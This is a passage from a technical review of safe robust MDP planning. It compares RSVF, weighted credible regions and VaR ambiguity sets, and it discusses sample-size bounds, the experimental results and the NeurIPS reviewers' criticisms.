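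These results show how the error shrinks with more data, but their constants are too large for a practical certificate. The main theorem requires only that the penalty's constant be "sufficiently large". A supporting lemma gives explicit constants, and one of its terms, as a fraction of the value range, is $26 \log\big(4N/((1-\gamma)\delta)\big)/n$, where $N$ is the total number of observations. With 100 observations for each of 40 pairs and $\gamma = 0.9$, this term alone is 3.9 times the range, and it drops below the range only with more than 400 observations per pair. A planner who needs a certificate from little data would do better to combine the leave-one-out grid with Hoeffding's inequality, as in the table.

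### Choosing a shape, then a size

*Learning-based Robust Optimization* (Hong, Huang and Lam, 2017) develops data splitting into a general method for robust optimization. In the problem it studies, a decision must satisfy a safety condition with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ over a random vector $\xi$, and the planner has only past observations of $\xi$.

The planner uses one part of the observations to choose a shape for the uncertainty set, such as an ellipsoid or a polytope. The shape defines a function $t(\xi)$ that measures how far out a point lies, so that a set of size $s$ is $\{\xi : t(\xi) \le s\}$. The other $n_2$ observations determine the size. The planner computes $t$ for each of them, sorts the results and sets $s$ to the $i$-th smallest. Each result falls below the true $1-\epsilon$ quantile of $t(\xi)$ with probability $1-\epsilon$, so the number that do has a binomial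 distribution. The planner uses this distribution to choose the smallest $i$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, fewer than $i$ results fall below the quantile. When fewer than $i$ do, the $i$-th smallest result is at or above the quantile, so the set contains $\xi$ with probability at least $1-\epsilon$.

Because $t$ turns each observation into a single number, the number of observations needed doesn't depend on the dimension of the problem. A valid $i$ exists whenever $n_2 \ge \log\delta / \log(1-\epsilon)$. At $\delta = 0.05$ this means 59 observations for $\epsilon = 0.05$, 299 for $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 2,995 for $\epsilon = 0.001$. With 100 decision variables and $\delta = \epsilon = 0.05$, scenario generation, which imposes the safety condition for every observed $\xi$, needs 2,331 observations.

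Hong and colleagues also use an earlier solution to reshape the set. The planner computes a provisional decision $\hat x$ from the first part of the data. The new shape is the set of outcomes for which $\hat x$ would be safe, and the planner uses the second part of the data to decide how much to tighten or loosen it. The final decision is safe with confidence $1-\delta$ even if $\hat x$ was not. If this step tightens the shape or leaves it unchanged, $\hat x$ is still allowed in the new problem, so the final decision is at least as good as $\hat x$.

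They tested this on a minimization problem with ten variables and 120 observations, split equally. Reshaping lowered the average objective from −785 to −943. It also raised the share of datasets that led to an unsafe decision from zero to 4.4%, close to the 5% limit.

In a robust MDP, the random vector is the transition vector and the provisional decision is a provisional value function $v'$. The reshaped set is the half-space $H(v')$, which is safe even if $v'$ is wrong. The method needs observations of the transition vector, but a dataset of transitions contains only the next states, so the planner has to use posterior samples instead. This makes splitting much easier, because drawing a second batch of posterior samples takes computing time but no additional data.

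### Too few samples in the tail

Using posterior samples twice is a concern even for a Bayesian planner. The argument that $\hat v$ is a constant assumes exact quantiles, but in practice the quantiles come from random samples. Petrik and Russell drew 1,000 samples per pair, assumed the sampling error was negligible, and left out the finite-sample analysis as simple but tedious.

The quantiles they need are far out in the tail. Their population model has 20 states and two actions, so at $\delta = 0.05$ the accepted risk per pair is $0.05/40$, or 0.125%. Of 1,000 samples, 1.25 fall in this tail on average. (The caption for that experiment gives a confidence of 90%, which would double this to 2.5.) At $\delta = 0.05$, the estimate of $g(v)$ is the second-smallest average. On average, the posterior probability of falling below the second smallest of 1,000 samples is 0.2%, which adds up to 8%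 over the 40 pairs, more than the accepted 5%. For a single pair, the estimated quantile has a 64% chance of being too high. Using the smallest average instead reduces this to 29%.

Under the rule of Hong and colleagues, the planner needs 2,396 samples for one pair to be 95% sure that the smallest average is no higher than the true quantile, or 5,345 per pair to be 95% sure for all 40 pairs at once. The smallest of 5,345 averages is usually much lower than necessary, though, as the probability of falling below it is only about 0.02%. With 100,000 samples, the planner can safely use roughly the 93rd smallest average, which leaves much less of the permitted risk unused.

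Lobo and colleagues analyse the accuracy of the quantile itself. To get within a small $\varepsilon$ of the true quantile with probability $1-\zeta$, they require about

$$M = \frac{\ln(2/\zeta)}{2\eta^2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, where $\eta$ is the posterior density at the quantile. The density is very low in the tail. For a normal posterior, moving from a risk of 5% to 0.125% raises this number by a factor of about 620. The formula is too pessimistic here, because it ignores that the number of samples in a small tail also varies less. The usual large-sample variance of a quantile gives a factor of about 16. Errors in a single update can also build up over the horizon, by a factor of up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the final value function.

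### Fresh posterior samples

Choosing a policy and a value function on the same samples makes the estimates optimistic, because the planner selects actions whose quantiles happen to come out high. Suppose a state has 30 equally good actions with independent posteriors, and the accepted risk is $0.05/30$, or 0.17%. With 1,000 samples, the planner again uses the second-smallest average for each action, then picks the action with the highest such value. The posterior probability that the true average is below that value is typically 0.57%, more than three times the accepted risk.

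RSVF adds another source of optimism. An estimated quantile that is too high makes its stopping test easier to pass. If the planner repeats the test on the same samples until every pair passes, it is more likely to stop at a value function whose quantiles were overestimated. Drawing new samples for each test removes this bias. With 40 pairs and a cap of 100 rounds, about 9,000 new samples per pair in each round keep the total chance of a misleading test below 5%, if the planner uses the smallest average as the quantile. Drawing new samples every round takes only computing time, whereas collecting new real observations for every iteration was infeasible.

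A planner who only needs a safe return estimate for the final policy can use far fewer samples. The planner draws new models and takes a low quantile of the policy's return under them, which keeps the risk at $\delta$ instead of $\delta/(SA)$. At $\delta = 0.05$, the lowest return among 59 new models is a safe estimate with 95% confidence over the sampling. With 1,000 new models, the planner can report the 39th lowest return, which is usually higher. Lobo and colleagues test on a separate set of posterior models in their experiments, so reusing samples doesn't inflate their reported returns.

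## How much tighter the adapted sets were in experiments

Three groups of experiments tested the adapted ambiguity sets, each with a different measure. Petrik and Russell measured the error of the bound, which is the absolute difference between the safe return estimate and the return of the truly optimal policy. Behzadian and colleagues measured the guaranteed return. Lobo and colleagues measured a low quantile of the policy's return over posterior models held out from training.

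These measures can disagree. In the example with states $a$, $b$ and $c$, credible intervals guarantee about 3.8 at $a$ and the VaR update guarantees 4.3, so the VaR update does better on the first two measures. But the example has no actions to choose between, so the third measure is about 4.86 for both methods. A tighter set improves the achieved return only if it changes the planner's policy.

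### A single update with known values

Petrik and Russell's simplest test has one state, one action and five possible next states, worth 1 to 5. They drew the true probabilities from a uniform Dirichlet prior, simulated 200 datasets of each size, and computed a 95% bound from each dataset using 1,000 posterior samples. They compared RSVF with credible balls, with two frequentist sets based on Hoeffding's inequality, and with the posterior mean, which offers no guarantee. Because they supplied the value function and ran RSVF for only one round, the test evaluates how RSVF constructs the set but not how it handles the circular dependency.

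Their results appear as curves, but an example gives an idea of the sizes involved. Suppose the dataset has 50 transitions, ten to each next state. The following figures use a normal approximation to the posterior:

| Method | Reported value | How often the true value is lower |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 3.00 | about half the time |
| RSVF | 2.69 | 5% |
| Credible ball | 2.29 | about 0.01% |
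| Hoeffding set, known ranking of the states | 2.16 | almost never |
| Hoeffding set, all value functions | 2.04 | almost never |

The order matches the published curves. Petrik and Russell also counted safety violations, the datasets for which the estimate exceeds the true return of the computed policy. RSVF had violations in about 5% of datasets, as intended, and the other robust methods had none. RSVF's rate confirms that the implementation works, but it isn't surprising, because with one known value function RSVF's estimate is the 5% quantile of the posterior.

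In a second version, the next states are stock levels in a warehouse and only the average demand is unknown. This one number determines all five transition probabilities, so the posterior is much narrower than under a uniform Dirichlet prior. The credible ball's advantage over the Hoeffding sets was larger here, and RSVF again gave the tightest safe bound.

### Full problems without a single violation

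In the two full problems, RSVF has to find the value function. On RiverSwim, RSVF was much better than both credible regions and Hoeffding sets, and credible regions were only slightly better than Hoeffding sets. This experiment used a uniform Dirichlet prior over all six states and 100 repetitions.

Petrik and Russell gave the Hoeffding sets an advantage in this comparison by treating every transition missing from the dataset as impossible, to make the sets less pessimistic. This suits RiverSwim, where the swimmer reaches only neighbouring positions, but it invalidates the formal guarantee because possible transitions can be missing by chance. With 20 observations, a next state with a true probability of 5% is missing from the data 36% of the time.

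The other full problem concerns an invasive species whose population grows exponentially up to a limit. Each period, a manager decides whether to pay for a treatment that slows the growth. The manager sees only a noisy count, which the model divides into 20 levels, and the growth equation serves as an informative prior. Credible regions were clearly better than Hoeffding sets, and RSVF was better still. Russel and Petrik's 2018 paper put the improvement over credible regions in a similar population model at "almost a factor of 2".

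That figure can't come from the printed algorithm, which would stop immediately and return the mean model's values. Those values would probably have exceeded the true return in many datasets, but Russel and Petrik report no violations, so their code probably differed from the printed version.

No robust method had a violation in any of the full problems, which Petrik and Russell take as a sign that RSVF is still too conservative. Zero violations in 100 repetitions implies, with 95% confidence, a true violation rate below about 3%. Russel and Petrik name three causes of this conservatism: the union bound, the approximate construction of the sets, and rectangularity.

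A rough calculation suggests that the union bound and rectangularity are enough to explain the absence of violations. If all six states of RiverSwim contribute equally to the uncertainty and their errors are independent and normal, even exact half-spaces at RSVF's risk level put the guaranteed return about 6.5 standard deviations below the mean. The true return would practically never fall that low, so the best possible rectangular sets would also have had no violations. The violation rate therefore can't be used to measure how much further RSVF's own construction lowers the guaranteed return.

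### Higher guarantees from reshaped credible regions

Behzadian and colleagues compared credible regions with equal weights against regions whose weights they had fitted to a provisional value function. They used five problems, with 20 simulated transitions for each state and action. The score is the normalized loss

$$\frac{\bar\rho - \hat\rho}{|\bar\rho|},$$

where $\hat\rho$ is the guaranteed return and $\bar\rho$ is the best return under the posterior mean. A loss of zero means that the guarantee equals this nominal return. The losses for L1 sets at $\delta = 0.05$ were as follows:

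| Problem | Bayesian, equal weights | Bayesian, fitted weights | Frequentist, equal weights | Frequentist, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Population growth | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Cart-pole | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

(Cart-pole is a standard control task in which a moving cart balances a pole. Behzadian and colleagues divided its continuous states into 200 cells.)

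Fitting the weights reduced the loss by a geometric mean factor of 2.8 in the Bayesian setting and 1.6 in the frequentist one. The frequentist average is mostly due to machine replacement, where the loss fell by a factor of 5.6. In three of the other four problems, it fell by less than 7%. The frequentist runs also used the same data to fit the weights and the radius, which violates the theorem's conditions.

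The returns in the paper's appendix don't quite match these losses. For cart-pole, the nominal return is 11.11 and the guarantees are 3.82 and 8.25, which gives losses of 0.66 and 0.26 instead of 0.77 and 0.12. Recomputing all five Bayesian ratios from the appendix lowers their geometric mean from 2.8 to 2.3. The improvement is still large, but the cart-pole result, the most impressive in the table, is doubtful.

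The choice of score also affects how large an improvement appears. In the inventory problem, the guarantee rose about fourfold, from 3.64 to 15.0, but the loss barely changed because the nominal return, 163.1, is much larger than either guarantee. On RiverSwim, the guarantee less than doubled, from 25,252 to 47,284, but the loss fell by more than half.

The Bayesian guarantees hold with less than the stated 95% confidence, because Behzadian and colleagues drew only 20 posterior samples. A ball just large enough to contain 20 samples misses a new one about 5% of the time, but 95% confidence on RiverSwim requires a miss rate of at most 0.42% per state-action pair. Both shapes of ambiguity set have this problem, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the guarantees.

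The appendix also includes a more complex way of choosing the weights, which minimizes a tighter bound on the span. It gave lower guarantees than the simple formula in all five Bayesian comparisons, for example 43,504 against 47,284 on RiverSwim. A likely reason is that recomputing the radius afterwards cancelled the gain.

### Returns on held-out models

Lobo and colleagues measured how well the policies themselves perform. For each problem, they generated one dataset, sampled transition models from the posterior, and trained each method on 80 models, or 800 in the larger of two population problems. They computed each policy's return under 100 to 1,000 separate test models and took the $\delta$ quantile of these returns.

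Their baselines include a "soft-robust" method, which they describe as maximizing the average return over the posterior. It ignores the low quantile, so comparing the other methods with it indicates what a planner gains by being cautious. The table gives the mean percentile return over nine or ten training runs. The third column shows the VaR method, the fourth shows its shortcut for normal posteriors, and the fifth shows the L1 credible region with fitted weights.

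| Problem | δ | VaR | VaR, normal | Weighted credible region | Soft-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.05 | 68.5 | 67.3 | 67.9 | 61.8 |
| | 0.15 | 83.5 | 92.3 | 82.0 | 115.3 |
| | 0.30 | 100.3 | 123.8 | 108.9 | 165.2 |
| Inventory | 0.05 | 458.0 | 452.8 | 454.1 | 460.6 |
| | 0.15 | 475.0 | 472.5 | 470.4 | 477.8 |
| | 0.30 | 483.1 | 482.9 | 481.1 | 484.5 |
| Population, small | 0.05 | −3,102 | −4,006 | −5,290 | −3,647 |
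| | 0.15 | −1,878 | −2,271 | −3,286 | −2,053 |
| | 0.30 | −1,118 | −1,514 | −2,252 | −692 |
| Population, large | 0.05 | −4,577 | −4,570 | −5,408 | −6,933 |
| | 0.15 | −3,338 | −3,141 | −4,257 | −3,869 |
| | 0.30 | −1,850 | −1,785 | −2,493 | −1,565 |

At $\delta = 0.05$, the VaR method did better than every credible region in all four problems, but by very different amounts. In the inventory problem, an unweighted credible ball scored 369.67 and VaR scored 457.95. Fitting the weights alone raised the credible region's score to 454.1, so most of this gap comes from the shape of the set. VaR's advantage was clearest in the population problems, where it improved on the weighted region by about 2,200 in the small version and 800 in the large one.

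On RiverSwim the difference is within the reported margin of error. Four of the methods, three of them based on credible regions, scored 67.27 in every run. They probably found the same policy, in which case the shape of the set affected only the bound.

Caution became a disadvantage at higher values of $\delta$. Lobo and colleagues acknowledge that the soft-robust method did better on RiverSwim and in the population problems at $\delta = 0.3$. Their figures put it ahead in the inventory problem too, and on RiverSwim at $\delta = 0.15$. The best possible percentile return is at least as high as that of any policy in the table, so the VaR policy's 100.3 on RiverSwim at $\delta = 0.3$ is at least 39% below the optimum. Even the weighted credible region did better there, with 108.9. This is consistent with the proof that VaR gives the highest guarantee among safe rectangular sets, because the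 proof concerns only the lower bound.

The reported margins of error understate how much the results could change with new data. Each training set is a random 80% of the same pool of posterior models, so any two share most of their models, and the pool itself comes from a single dataset.

Lobo and colleagues and Behzadian and colleagues compare their methods with the plain credible balls from the paper that introduced RSVF, but not with RSVF itself. Lobo and colleagues also inaccurately describe RSVF as a method that builds credible sets. With exact quantiles, VaR is already known to give a guarantee at least as high as RSVF's, but a test could still show how often RSVF stops without the fallback and whether its policies achieve similar returns.

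### The reviewers' objections

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published the reviews of Petrik and Russell's 2019 RSVF paper. The meta-reviewer called the theoretical contribution significant and the experiments "adequate to support the theory". The reviewers raised several doubts about the experiments and about Bayesian safety in general.

One reviewer criticized the experiments as very basic and pointed out that RSVF did worse than the unsafe mean model on every task. In the second criticism, the reviewer misreads the plots, which show the error of an estimate. A safe estimate has to be low enough to leave a margin for mistakes. The mean model leaves no such margin and is too high about half the time, so one would expect its error to be smaller. A fair test of caution would compare how the policies perform when the true model is unfavourable, as Lobo and colleagues later did for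 other methods.

The objection about size is harder to answer. Petrik and Russell chose small problems so that errors from approximating the value function would not distort the results. But RSVF's largest test has only 20 states and two actions, and the method needs more computation and more extreme quantiles as problems grow. Lobo and colleagues ran both weighted regions and the VaR method on an inventory problem with 900 state-action pairs, and all their experiments together took about three hours on a cluster running 120 threads. This suggests that those two methods are practical at that scale, but it doesn't show that RSVF would be.

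The same reviewer objected that a Bayesian guarantee is only as good as its prior, whereas a concentration inequality works for any MDP. That is true, and no modelling choice removes the dependence on the prior, but the more general guarantee is often too weak to use. In the inventory problem, policies from the Hoeffding sets had a percentile return of zero, compared with more than 450 for the VaR method. A planner with real knowledge, such as a growth equation for a pest, would lose a lot by ignoring it.

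No experiment deliberately used a bad prior, though the reviewer suggested it. The closest is RSVF's test on RiverSwim, where the uniform prior allows jumps between distant positions that never occur in the real process. The robust methods had no violations there, but their bounds were so conservative that a moderately wrong prior would probably not have caused any. Lobo and colleagues drew their test models from the same posterior as their training models, which assumes that the prior is right.

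The reviewer's most basic question was why a planner who trusts the prior needs robustness at all, since such a planner could compute the Bayes-optimal policy, the one with the highest average return over the posterior. A robust policy aims instead to limit the harm if the true model is a bad one. This matters to a hospital that adopts one treatment policy, because it faces one true model, and a policy with a high average over possible models can still do badly if the true one is among the worst.

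The reviewer is right, however, that the guarantee alone doesn't require a robust MDP, because fresh posterior models can certify any policy. Robust planning is worthwhile only if it finds policies with better low quantiles. In the experiments of Lobo and colleagues, it did so in three of four problems at $\delta = 0.05$ and in none at $\delta = 0.3$, if we treat the soft-robust method as a stand-in for the Bayes-optimal policy.

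The Bayes-optimal policy is also hard to compute, because the average return over the posterior doesn't in general satisfy a Bellman equation. A planner with enough computing time could run both an average-maximizing method and a robust one, estimate a low quantile of each policy's return on the same posterior models, and choose the policy with the higher quantile.
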